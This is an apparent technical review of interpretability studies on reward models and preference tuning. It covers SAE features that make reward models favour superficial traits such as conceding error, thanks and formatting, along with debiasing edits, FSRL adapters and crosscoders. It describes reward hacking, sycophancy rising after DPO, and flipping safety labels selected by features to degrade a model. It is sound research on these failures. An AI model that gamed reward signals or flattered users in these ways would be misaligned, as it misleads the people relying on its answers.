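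Ablating 32,000 features one by one would have been slow, so the researchers started with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every feature at once. If a feature has strength f, removing it changes the reward r by roughly −f · ∂r/∂f. This gradient can change as the feature shrinks, so they averaged it over four steps between f and zero. They then ablated only the 300 features with the largest estimated effects to measure their actual effects. This took about a hundredth as much computation as ablating all 32,000.

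Some of the features with large effects responded to superficial details of the text. Ablating a feature for "I don't know" raised one chosen response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. On a test prompt where "I don't know" was the intended answer, that answer scored lower than both an irrelevant statement about the capital of France and a "yo mama" joke. Several features fired on parts of web addresses, such as the slashes after "https:", and lowered the score. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score. Telling the user "you're right" and conceding an error also raised the score on several factual questions.

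One feature penalises repeated text. In a test of whether its effect was specific to repetition, using five questions and four paraphrases, ablating the feature raised the scores of exact repeats the most, had a small effect on paraphrases, and did not change the scores of ordinary answers.

However, ablation rarely removed an entire effect. Ablating the top five web-address features didn't close the reward gap between a response with a made-up address and the irrelevant fact about Paris. Ablating four features related to thanks returned the score to the plain answer's level in only two of the padded versions. Three features for conceding error accounted for only part of the gain. Riggs and Brinkmann give no overall percentage, and say only that they couldn't explain all of the reward differences with the features after a couple of hours of trying.

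Part of the remainder may belong to related features that they didn't find. The SAEs on later layers were also worse, and Riggs suggests that a reward model's later layers may not consist of sparse combinations of features. The list comes from the most extreme pairs, so it isn't a fair sample of what the model rewards. Many other features seemed to track real quality, such as staying on topic.

### Would reading the examples have been enough?

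One commenter on the study asked whether the SAEs were needed, since researchers could instead read high-scoring responses, notice that many contain "thank you", add the phrase to other responses and see whether the score rises. The commenter believed that AI companies already find biases such as a preference for length this way.

Riggs replied that features help both to suggest hypotheses and to isolate effects. Someone who shortens a response to test for length might also remove the final full stop, which affects the score too. A list of reward-relevant features would reveal this mistake. But Riggs conceded that the method, as it stood, was unlikely to find all the spurious features in a large dataset. Nobody compared the two approaches directly.

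Another commenter, nostalgebraist, searched the training data for the strings themselves. "https://" appeared only in the chosen response in 199 pairs and only in the rejected response in 940. Marking down responses with web addresses would therefore give the right answer in 83% of these pairs, so it isn't surprising that the model learned something like this rule. For "I don't know", the counts were 165 and 230, so a similar rule would be right only 58% of the time.

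These counts also show that the rules often fail on the training data. nostalgebraist suggested that on the pairs where they fail, other features might outweigh the crude one, or the crude one might not fire. The test prompts were also unlike the training data, so the results might only show that the model handles unfamiliar text badly. Riggs agreed that this probably explains the "Thank you. No problem!" result, and considered the model weak in general.

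In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since automated something close to the first reader's alternative. They train a language model to compare two scored responses and describe what earned one the higher score. The model first learns to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. It then proposes several explanations for each pair, and another language model tests each explanation by adding the trait it describes to the lower-scoring response and removing that trait from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the first change raises the score and the second lowers it. He, Wu and colleagues then train the explainer with DPO, using passing explanations as the chosen ones and failing explanations as the rejected ones.

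They tested the explainer on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models. After DPO, between 41% and 48% of the 4-billion-parameter explainer's explanations passed both tests, up from 27% to 38% before DPO. GPT-4o's pass rate was 35% to 38%. More than half of the trained explainer's explanations still failed at least one test. Some of these failures may be due to the rewriting, which can change other things along with the intended trait, as Riggs warned.

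Researchers identified six suspicious traits from 50 response pairs scored by RM-Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, including padding, polished vocabulary, repeating the user's context, assertive wording and precise-looking uncertainty ranges. They then fine-tuned the model on pairs whose rejected response had been rewritten to include such traits. This raised its accuracy from 70.2% to 78.7% on a reward-hacking benchmark, where the worse response is designed to look good. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on knowing the traits.

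The comparison did not include SAE features, so it doesn't settle whether they find anything that this approach would miss.

### Building the score out of features

An SAE added to a finished reward model always leaves some of the score unexplained. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid this by making the SAE part of the reward model. Their design, SARM, starts with an SAE trained on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model. They discard all the layers above it and the SAE's decoder, and attach a reward head directly to the feature strengths:

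r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i at the final token and wᵢ is its learned weight. In the version built from the 8-billion-parameter model, at most 192 of 65,536 features are active at once. The sum is exact, with no error term.

After training on 80,000 preference pairs, a feature that GPT-4o labelled as harmful advice had a weight of −0.00088, and one labelled as calculations and programming had a weight of +0.00080. The reward model trained on these pairs scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, compared with 71.8 for a strong conventional model with nearly twice as many parameters. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the encoder of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a random layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4, so the pretrained features help.

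They also increased the weight of the feature most associated with safety, which raised scores for safe responses to safety prompts and hardly changed other scores. Changing a weight can affect only responses where the feature is active, so this test shows that the feature is fairly selective.

The feature labels are less reliable than the calculations. One feature labelled "ethical considerations" also fires on a stock closing line that invites further questions. Training also changes the layers below the fixed encoder, so a feature can come to respond to different things than it did in the original model. Zhang and colleagues partly address this by labelling features after training.

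### Using features to find influential training pairs

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, use features to trace a reward model's judgements of safety back to its training data. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on each model's activations. Each feature gets a score

s = (c − j) / (c + j + C),

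where c is its total activation on chosen responses, j is its total on rejected ones, and C is the average of c + j over all features. The constant C stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated how closely each of the top features relates to safety, from 1 to 5, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 features rated 5. On a separate sample of 500 features, GPT-4o's rating matched a human's exactly more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than 2.

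The top-ranked feature has a score of +0.59, meaning it is more active on chosen responses, even though GPT-4o describes it as detecting content that contains or promotes harm. Perhaps it fires when a response discusses harm, as refusals often do.

To test the features, Shi and colleagues used them to find pairs in which the chosen response looked much safer than the rejected one. They flipped the labels on some of those pairs and trained new reward models. The table shows the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter model for different ways of selecting which 5% of the labels to flip.

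| How they chose the labels to flip | Safety accuracy | Chat accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| no labels flipped | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| at random | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| largest gap in reward | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

Flipping the labels of pairs selected by their feature scores reduced safety performance without reducing chat performance. Flipping just 0.5% of the labels, or about 500 pairs, reduced safety accuracy to 83.1%. The same scores can also be used to improve a dataset, though the effect is smaller. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2%.

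These results show that the features identify training pairs that matter for safety, but not that the reward model computes its score from those features, because the experiment changes the data without directly changing the features. A simpler filter, such as a language model asked which pairs concern safety, might have found many of the same pairs.

### Removing features from the score

Switching off features inside the reward model tests more directly whether the score depends on them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this for formatting in *SteerRM*. They generated 500 responses in two versions, with and without Markdown, and looked for features that were consistently more active on the Markdown version. They set the top ten of these features to zero in six Llama-based reward models.

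The benchmark, RM-Bench, varies which response has the better formatting. The ablation raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 percentage points when the incorrect response was better formatted. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points when the correct response was better formatted, and by only 1.0 when the two had the same formatting. This is what one would expect if the reward models had been using those features as a shortcut.

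Sun and colleagues found most of the formatting features in layers 1 to 3, and features found in one reward model also reduced the bias in others built on Llama 3.1. Their SAEs were trained only on the original Llama model, so the results support Riggs's guess that reward models mostly reuse features from pretraining, at least for formatting. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar inheritance for values. After layer 9, however, the SAEs no longer fit the reward models well, so Sun and colleagues searched only up to that layer. Later layers, which reward training seems to have changed more, could also contain formatting features.

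Sun and colleagues conclude that SAEs are necessary for this kind of correction. When they subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain activations instead, overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, close to guessing. That alternative is crude, however, because it subtracts the same vector from every response, whether or not it contains Markdown. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, got better results without an SAE. They found a direction p for each bias by averaging activations, then removed only the part of h that lies along it:

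h′ = h − (p · h)p.

In five reward models this reduced biases related to length, uncertainty and the position of an answer, without significantly reducing general accuracy.

Their measurements also suggest that stronger reward models share the GPT-J model's bias against "I don't know". All five reward models, including some of the best available, gave higher scores to wrong answers stated directly than to the same wrong answers with an expression of doubt. Length bias, however, had reversed in several newer models, which penalised long correct answers.

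Sycophancy and a bias towards particular language models' writing styles resisted this treatment. Fein and colleagues think these biases are entangled with signs of real quality, so no single direction captures them.

Because the reward head is linear, removing p from h has the same effect on the score as removing p from w. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits w this way, using several directions at once, each estimated from pairs where a bad response had fooled the reward model. Averaged over eight reward models, accuracy on the targeted kinds of failure rose by 21.1 percentage points. For every model, the best setting subtracted between 1.1 and 2.5 times the component of w along those directions. Because this is more than the whole component, the edited models penalise these directions instead of ignoring them, which may help on the benchmark but could also penalise good responses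 that share them. *BiasReducer* (2026) also edits w, to reduce biases towards features such as length, confidence and sycophancy.

### Why a large contribution can have little effect

The simplest way to look for the source of a score is to split it among the network's parts. Since h is the sum of the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, the score is the sum of each output's dot product with w, plus a constant. Nadaf calls this linear attribution and compares it with activation patching in two open reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM. To patch each of the 64 blocks, he replaces its output on the preferred response with its output on the other response and measures the change in score.

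If attribution were a good guide to which blocks matter, the two methods would rank the blocks similarly. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Type of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

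Attribution did not predict the effect of patching in either model. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, attribution was highest for the last three MLP blocks, but patching had its largest effects in the first two layers.

One reason is that attribution counts only what a block writes directly along w. Suppose an early block marks a response as a refusal, using a direction at right angles to w, and a later block reads the mark and lowers the score by 5. Attribution assigns the whole drop to the later block, but patching the early block removes the mark and so raises the score by 5.

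Nadaf also points to redundancy, since other late blocks may compensate for the patched one. But redundancy can't explain why patching the last MLP block had almost no effect, because no block comes after it. Perhaps that block contributes about the same to both responses, in which case swapping its outputs would change little. Or the swap may not have lined up the final tokens of two responses of different lengths.

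The large effects also need careful interpretation. Patching the first MLP block changed the score by 30.3, although the average score gap between the two responses in Skywork's helpfulness pairs is only 6.4. This suggests that the patch disrupted the model's processing in general, rather than only transferring the difference between the responses.

The correlations come from a single pair of each type, so the exact values could easily change with more data. They also concern whole blocks, and Nadaf has not yet tested whether an individual feature's reward alignment, w · dᵢ, predicts the effect of ablating it. Riggs and Brinkmann used a different measure, attribution patching, which includes indirect effects because its gradients pass through the later layers. They checked its results by ablation.

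Nadaf added directions for six concepts to Skywork's activations, and in every case the score rose linearly with the amount added. The increase per unit was always about 2.9 times the cosine of the angle between the direction and w, so the experiment added little evidence beyond the dot product. Confidence and hedging both raised the score, although they are nearly opposites. The two directions may share something else that the model rewards.

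### From the reward model to the policy

If changing a feature changes the score, training pushes the policy to produce or avoid whatever activates that feature. This pressure can be very strong. With β = 0.1, if a response with a one-in-a-million probability scored 1 point higher than all the others, its probability would rise to about 2% at the theoretical optimum.

In real training, the policy learns from responses it produces, so it might never find a high-scoring response that is very rare. The GPT-J model's high scores for "Thank you. No problem!" may be an example, since Riggs believes the assistant never uses that phrase in the training data. A policy that starts from similar data might never discover that the phrase earns a high reward.

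During training, the policy may start to produce unusual text, and the reward model may respond to it in ways that no study of the original preference pairs would reveal. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) finds that reward models often reverse their preferences when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, and attributes this to features that are predictive but fragile. The paper proposes monitoring those features during policy training as future work.

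A reward model that scores higher on benchmarks doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. In the experiments in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies. The accuracy gains from removing biased features are therefore only indirect evidence that a policy trained on the corrected model would improve.

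A feature in the reward model does not show how the policy works, because a policy could learn to avoid web addresses without containing anything like the reward model's detectors for them.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained policies with DPO, using a small reward model built on 256 SAE directions to discard unreliable preference pairs before each round. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, this gave better results on a safety dataset than filtering with any of the other reward models they tried. So scores based on SAE features can be useful for training, but this doesn't show that the policy learned any particular feature. Showing that would require removing a feature from the reward model, training a policy on the edited scores and checking whether its behaviour changed. Nadaf lists this as an experiment still to be done.

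## Does preference optimisation work through style or through substance?

Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights at once, which makes it hard to tell which concepts the model has learned to use more. Ferrao and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing the model and training only an adapter, an add-on network that adjusts SAE features at a single layer. Everything the adapter learns from the preference data is therefore a change to features that already have labels. They call the method feature steering with reinforcement learning (FSRL), although it trains with the SimPO loss on fixed preference pairs. They conclude that the adapter lowers the loss mostly by changing style, and that good presentation serves as a proxy for quality in the preference data.

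### An adapter that can only adjust features

For each token, the adapter takes the residual-stream vector x and computes a number zᵢ for every feature in the SAE's dictionary. A soft threshold τ turns this number into an adjustment:

vᵢ = sign(zᵢ) · max(|zᵢ| − τ, 0).

Suppose τ is 0.1. The adapter then raises the feature's strength by 0.3 if zᵢ is 0.4, lowers it by 0.3 if zᵢ is −0.4, and leaves it alone if zᵢ is between −0.1 and 0.1. Training also penalises the total size of the adjustments, so most features stay as they were. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the adapter adjusts an average of 95 out of about 65,000 features per token.

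The new strengths are f′ᵢ = max(fᵢ + vᵢ, 0), because an SAE feature can't be less than off. The decoder turns them back into a vector, and the system adds back the part of x that the SAE had failed to reconstruct:

x′ = decoder(f′) + (x − decoder(f)).

If the adapter changes nothing, x′ equals x and the model runs exactly as before.

Ferrao and colleagues trained adapters for Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it, which Google had already tuned to follow instructions. Both adapters work at layer 12, out of 26 layers in the smaller model and 42 in the larger one. The prompts come from UltraFeedback, a large collection of general instructions. Meng and colleagues had built the response pairs for their work on SimPO. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote five responses to each prompt, and a reward model, ArmoRM, picked the best and the worst instead of a person. The results therefore depend on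 ArmoRM's rankings, which may differ from people's.

In these runs β is 10 and the target margin γ is 5, so a model that assigns both responses the same average log-probability per token has a loss of −log σ(−5), or about 5.01. The 2B model starts at 6.99, so it probably assigns higher per-token probability to the rejected responses. The trained adapter lowers the loss to 2.58, which would put the chosen response ahead by 0.25 nats per token if every pair had the same gap.

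A simpler intervention does much worse than the adapter. Ferrao and colleagues averaged the difference between activations on chosen and rejected responses and added the resulting vector at every token. The best version of this fixed vector gave a loss of 5.39. Most of what the adapter achieves therefore depends on making different adjustments in different contexts.

### Which features the adapter relies on

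The feature descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features. A language model, DeepSeek V3, classified each description by whether it concerned style and, separately, by whether it concerned matters such as ethics, safety or honesty. The paper calls features in the second category alignment features.

With the adapter, style features' share of active features rises by 155% in the 2B model and 256% in the 9B model, to about 2.6 and 3.6 times the original share. Alignment features' share falls by 44% and 54%, respectively.

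To see which adjustments affect the loss, Ferrao and colleagues also ran the earlier style ablation on the 9B model and ablated the alignment features in both models. The table gives the SimPO losses.

| | Gemma-2-2B-it | Gemma-2-9B-it |
|---|---|---|
| full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| adjustments to style features off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| adjustments to alignment features off | 2.63 | 2.67 |

In the 2B model, removing the style adjustments worsens performance by 2.54 and removing the alignment adjustments worsens it by 0.05, a ratio of about 51. Style features make up 23.55% of the features and alignment features 17.05%, so the ratio per feature is lower, at about 37. In the 9B model, the figures are 0.75 and 0.21, a ratio of only 3.6. The 9B dictionary has fewer style features than alignment features, so the ratio per feature is higher, at about 6 in the main results. The paper uses 4.83 for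 this model in its sensitivity analysis, but the discrepancy doesn't change the direction of the result.

This normalisation corrects for how many features each group contains, but not for how often or how strongly the adapter adjusts them. The ratio of 37 therefore measures how much this adapter relies on style features. It doesn't mean that adjusting a style feature is 37 times as effective as adjusting an alignment feature by the same amount.

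### Retraining without the style features

An adapter that can adjust style features may rely on them even if adjusting other features could achieve the same loss. Ferrao and colleagues tested this by training new adapters that could not adjust style features.

In the 2B model, the original adapter reduced the loss by 4.41, from 6.99 to 2.58. Switching off its style adjustments after training left only 42% of that reduction, but an adapter trained without them from the start achieved 70%, with the loss settling at 3.90. The adapter uses style because that is the easiest way to reduce the loss, but features outside the style group can reduce it by much more than the first ablation suggests.

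Masking the style features affected the two models' benchmark scores differently. TruthfulQA tests whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions, and GSM8K consists of school-level mathematics problems. In the 2B model, masking raised the TruthfulQA score from 56.10 to 60.13 but lowered the GSM8K score from 7.05 to 1.97. In the 9B model, it raised GSM8K from 0.00 to 18.57 and TruthfulQA by only 0.8 points.

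Ferrao and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each model uses style features. They found that while the original models read benchmark questions, style features made up between 46% and 53% of total feature strength in the 2B model and between 16% and 21% in the 9B model. On their account, style features in the smaller model are mixed up with everything else, so an adapter that can't adjust them has to use less effective features, and the errors build up over a long calculation. In the larger model the features are more separate, and blocking them mainly removes noise that the adapter had introduced.

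This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact, and the two models' dictionaries also differ in size. It also weakens the main conclusion for the 2B model. If about half of all feature strength belongs to the style group, many of those features must do more than control presentation. Adjusting them may simply be an effective way to change the model's output in general.

The original 2B adapter ran words together without spaces and scattered bold markers through its answers to three prompts, about Broadway actors, state names and the music of the 1920s. Its five most strongly used features were the same on all three prompts, and they included ones labelled as legal terminology and mathematical notation. The adapter trained without style features wrote readable but florid prose. Its answer on state names began with "The genesis of American state appellations reflects a tapestry".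 The adapter also credited Duke Ellington with a "Rhapsody in C-&-F".

The adapter's adjustments to style features lower the loss, but the text they produce in these samples is clearly badly formatted, so it is problematic to call the result a preference for good style.

### Does the adapter stand for ordinary fine-tuning?

The 9B results are the strongest reason for doubt. The adapter scores 0.00 on GSM8K, whereas a 9B model with full SimPO training scores 77.78 in the same paper. The adapter's training is meant to make responses more preferable, but it also does badly on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares a model's answers with those of a strong reference model. It wins 0.20% of the time, which is fewer than two of the benchmark's 805 comparisons.

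Full SimPO training had the opposite effect on this model. *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card* (Meng, Xia and Chen) reports that the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate rose from 51.1% to 72.4%, while GSM8K went from 87.4 to 88.0. (These GSM8K scores come from a different test setup, so they are not comparable with 77.78.) The two runs also used different pairs. Gemma itself wrote the responses for the fully trained model, whereas Llama 3 wrote those for the adapter. Some of the damage could therefore come from training on another model's text, but nobody has yet tested this by fully training the 9B model on the adapter's pairs.

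The first version of the paper reports that full SimPO training of the 2B model on the same data lowered its GSM8K score from 53.15 to 4.40, so at this size ordinary fine-tuning did as much damage as the adapter. Mathematical ability also fell when Meng and colleagues applied several preference methods to Llama 3.

This can happen partly because the loss compares the probabilities of two existing responses and doesn't evaluate text the model generates. SimPO also has no reference model, so nothing in the formula penalises a policy for drifting into unreadable text. Meng and colleagues rely mainly on a small learning rate and varied data to prevent this. Training Llama 3 at one learning rate raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 26.0% to 44.6% and lowered its GSM8K score by only 1.5 points. Doubling the learning rate raised the win rate to 53.7% but brought GSM8K down from 78.5 to 57.4. Ferrao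 and colleagues chose their adapter's settings using the loss and the number of adjusted features, neither of which can reveal broken text.

GSM8K is particularly sensitive to this because the model has to write out a solution, whereas TruthfulQA, in the form used here, only compares the probabilities of ready-made answers. A model that has lost the ability to write can therefore still score well on TruthfulQA, and a score of exactly zero on GSM8K may reflect unreadable answers more than lost reasoning.

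The paper's comparison of adapter designs shows that adapters with almost the same loss can perform very differently. An earlier adapter, which used a different SAE and could push features below zero, reached a loss of 2.60, compared with 2.58 for the final one, but scored 44.05 on GSM8K, compared with 7.05. The size of the style effect also varies. In the first version of the paper, the adapter could only raise features, and adjusted about 930 of them per token. The share of style features rose by 2% to 4%, and the share of alignment features fell by 5% to 11%. The later results point in the same direction, but their figure of 155% clearly depends heavily on the adapter's design.

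### The equivalence to low-rank updates

Ferrao and colleagues argue mathematically that the adapter is a valid form of fine-tuning. They relate it to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular method that freezes a weight matrix W and learns a small correction ΔW of low rank, meaning it can act along only a limited number of directions.

The argument looks at inputs so close together that no zᵢ crosses its threshold. Among these inputs, the adapter adjusts a fixed set of k features, and its effect is linear apart from a constant:

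x′ = (I + A)x + c, with A = D M Wₐ.

Wₐ contains the adapter's weights, M keeps only the k features in use, and D is the SAE's decoder. When a later layer multiplies x′ by its weight matrix W, the result is

W x′ = (W + WA)x + Wc.

The layer would compute the same output from the original x if its weights had changed by ΔW = WA and it had an extra constant term. The rank of WA is at most k, the number of active features, which is 95 here, while the model's activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions.

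The derivation shows that the adapter's changes belong to the same family as LoRA's, but LoRA can make many changes that the adapter can't, and full fine-tuning can make still more, in every layer. The correction WA also varies with the input, since M depends on which features are in use, whereas LoRA learns one correction for all inputs. The proof also leaves out the residual connections that carry x′ past each layer. Even without these limitations, showing what the adapter can express would not show which changes ordinary training would make.

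Evidence that ordinary preference tuning is itself a kind of steering would be another reason to trust the adapter. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *D-STEER* that DPO learns a shallow steering vector, which shifts activations towards preferred outputs without changing what the model believes. But if one vector were enough, the fixed vectors that Ferrao and colleagues tried should have done better. The best of them achieved about 36% of the adapter's reduction in loss. These vectors came from averaging and acted at one layer, so the comparison doesn't directly test Raina and colleagues' claim.

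### A baseline that looks wrong

The MMLU result also needs caution. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions with four options each, so guessing gives 25%. The first version of the paper reports that full SimPO training raised Gemma-2-2B-it's score from 30.14%, barely better than guessing, to 50.28%.

Preference tuning is unlikely to teach a model enough to explain the apparent gain on MMLU. In *DSPA*, Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used the same evaluation software on a version of Gemma-2-2B that they had fine-tuned on conversations from HH-RLHF. It scored 47.9 both before and after DPO on UltraFeedback. The SimPO model card likewise shows almost no change for the 9B model, from 72.7 to 72.2. The likeliest explanation for the untrained model's score of 30.14 is a problem with the test, such as a prompt format that the model handled badly. If so, training helped the model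 handle the format, and the higher score isn't evidence of improved knowledge.

The error doesn't affect the loss measurements, which come from UltraFeedback.

### What counts as substance?

The comparison between style and alignment features leaves out most of what people mean by substance. The instructions given to DeepSeek V3 defined alignment features using a list of concepts that includes morality, deception, flattery, power-seeking, harmful content and refusals. Features for factual knowledge, mathematics and specific subjects counted as unrelated to alignment unless they directly involved such a concept. At least 59% of the features in the 2B dictionary are neither style nor alignment features, and features related to whether an answer is correct or relevant would mostly be among them.

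With the style adjustments switched off, the 2B adapter still does better than the untrained model by 1.87. The alignment adjustments account for very little of the loss in the full adapter, so features related to neither style nor alignment probably provide most of this improvement. The small role of alignment features is less surprising given that UltraFeedback consists of general instructions, few of which raise ethical questions, and that Google had already trained the models to behave safely.

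The style category is also broad, covering bullet points, headings, punctuation, capital letters, code syntax, text length and signs of a formal or informal tone. A model can't write a good answer to a programming question without adjusting some of these.

To check how accurately DeepSeek had sorted the descriptions, one of the researchers labelled 300 of them for each category and model without seeing DeepSeek's labels. Agreement, measured by a correlation coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.764 for style and 0.448 for alignment in the 2B model, and 0.461 for style and 0.548 for alignment in the 9B model. Both the researcher and DeepSeek judged written descriptions, so this doesn't test whether the descriptions fit the features.

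The paper's sensitivity analysis addresses features that DeepSeek wrongly included in a group. In the 2B sample, the researcher agreed with 69 of the 74 style labels but only 27 of the 49 alignment labels. Ferrao and colleagues assume the worst case for their conclusion, in which the wrongly included features contributed nothing to the loss. The correctly labelled alignment features then have a larger average effect than first estimated, and the ratio falls from 36.78 to 21.73 for the 2B model and from 4.83 to 3.11 for the 9B model.

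These lower bounds are reassuring about one kind of error, but they don't allow for style features that DeepSeek missed. In the 9B sample, it missed 44 of the 67 that the researcher identified. If the whole dictionary is similar, most of the style adjustments may have stayed on during the 9B ablation, and the true effect of style could be larger than 0.75. So the sorting errors don't all bias the result towards the paper's conclusion. More fundamentally, no correction to the two groups can show how style compares with correctness, because correctness wasn't one of them.

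### An independent test with a different answer

The work by Wedgwood and colleagues comes closest to a replication. It also uses UltraFeedback and Gemma 2 models, but its method, DSPA, does not train an adapter. For each preference pair, they calculated the share of response tokens on which each late-layer SAE feature was active, and subtracted the rejected response's share from the chosen one's. They then averaged these differences over pairs whose prompts activated the same features. When the model answers a new prompt, DSPA looks up the features typical of rejected responses to that kind of prompt and lowers them on any token where they are already active.

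Unlike the FSRL adapter, this produces usable text. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o rates answers from 1 to 10, the 2B model's score rose from 3.91 to 4.39 and the 9B model's from 4.39 to 5.02. DPO on the same data gave 4.36 and 5.05. On AlpacaEval, the 2B model's score rose but the 9B model's fell slightly.

To see what the data favoured overall, Wedgwood and colleagues took the 50 features most associated with chosen responses in the 9B model and the 50 most associated with rejected ones. They used GPT-5-mini to sort these, and 50 random features for comparison, into four categories.

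| Category | Chosen | Rejected | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourse (managing the conversation) | 28 | 34 | 15 |
| grammatical words | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| content | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| structure | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Features for structure, the category closest to formatting, were no more common than in the random sample. Discourse features were the most common. Those associated with rejected responses included features for filler phrases, polite openings and first-person statements of opinion. The only feature directly concerned with safety responded to illegal or clearly harmful activities, and its association with rejected responses was the second strongest of all.

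Wedgwood and colleagues point out that their results differ from FSRL's. Both studies found that features for particular topics or ethical concepts play a small part, but they disagree about formatting. Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Wedgwood and colleagues looked at layer 39, close to the output, whereas the FSRL adapter works at layer 12. They started from models tuned on HH-RLHF, and their pairs, unlike FSRL's, weren't all written by one Llama model. The categories also overlap, since FSRL's definition of style includes signs of tone that Wedgwood and colleagues might call discourse. Nobody has systematically checked GPT-5-mini's categories against human judgement, so the counts are approximate.

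Together, the studies support a broader claim than the one about formatting. On UltraFeedback, the features that best separate chosen from rejected responses have more to do with how an answer is presented than with which ethical concepts it involves. The studies provide much less evidence about whether the chosen answers were also more accurate.

### Style in human and model judgements

Much of the behavioural evidence, which doesn't depend on feature labels, also points to style. Voters on Chatbot Arena favour Markdown, and the ranking of models shifts noticeably when the organisers adjust for length and formatting. Reward models are also biased towards certain styles. For example, Fein and colleagues found a bias towards the writing styles of particular models.

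The fully trained 9B SimPO model fits this pattern. Its knowledge score barely moved and its mathematics score rose slightly, but language models acting as judges rated its answers much higher. Meng and colleagues also submitted the model to Chatbot Arena, where public votes ranked it 25th, compared with 36th for the original model. Ferrao and colleagues suggest that amplified style features explain this success. But the votes could also reflect more complete or relevant answers, which tests of knowledge and mathematics wouldn't measure. Comparing the two models' answers with formatting held constant would help to separate these possibilities.

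Wedgwood and colleagues report a similar ambiguity in their results. Their 9B model's gains on MT-Bench extended to coding, mathematics and science questions, and its AlpacaEval answers were slightly shorter than before, so length alone doesn't explain the improvement. But a language model judged the answers, and the researchers call for human evaluation and for judging that controls for style.

Training on other preference data has changed what models say as well as how they say it. For example, refusals fell and sycophancy rose after DPO on Dolci. Even on Chatbot Arena, a refusal hurt a response more than Markdown helped it.

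## Which features differ between a model before and after tuning?

Model diffing compares a model's activations on the same text before and after training. Researchers use it to study what ordinary training does to the model's own weights, which an adapter attached to a frozen model can't show. The simplest version applies one SAE to both models, but an SAE trained on one model has no feature for a concept that only the other represents. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on both models at once, so in principle it can find features that tuning added or removed.

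### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder reads both models' activations on the same token of the same text. Its encoder combines them into a single list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Each feature has two directions, dᵢ for the base model and d′ᵢ for the tuned one, and two decoders use them to rebuild the two activation vectors:

base model: ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

tuned model: ĥ′ = b′ + f₁d′₁ + f₂d′₂ + f₃d′₃ + …

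In an ordinary SAE every direction has length one. Here the lengths are free, and they carry the information about which model uses a feature. If a feature helps to rebuild only the tuned model's activations, dᵢ has no purpose and its length should shrink to zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, summarise the two lengths with a ratio from earlier crosscoder work:

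Δ = ½ · [1 + (‖d′‖ − ‖d‖) / max(‖d′‖, ‖d‖)].

A value of 0 means that only the base model uses the feature, 1 means that only the tuned model does, and 0.5 means that the lengths are equal. Minder and colleagues call a feature base-only if its value is below 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is above 0.9.

| Feature | Length in base model | Length in chat model | Δ | Class |
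|---|---|---|---|---|
| names of cities | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | shared |
| polite requests | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | none of the three |
| refusing a request | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.95 | chat-only |

When the "polite requests" feature has strength 4 on a token, it adds a vector of length 2 to the base model's reconstruction and one of length 4 to the chat model's.

The original crosscoder keeps the features sparse with a penalty like the one in an ordinary SAE. Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus

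λ · [f₁(‖d₁‖ + ‖d′₁‖) + f₂(‖d₂‖ + ‖d′₂‖) + …].

This is called an L1 penalty, and it turns out to create chat-only features that aren't real.

### Features that only looked new

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version. The features fell into three clear groups by their Δ values. The chat-only group contained 3,176 features, but most of them were also present in the base model.

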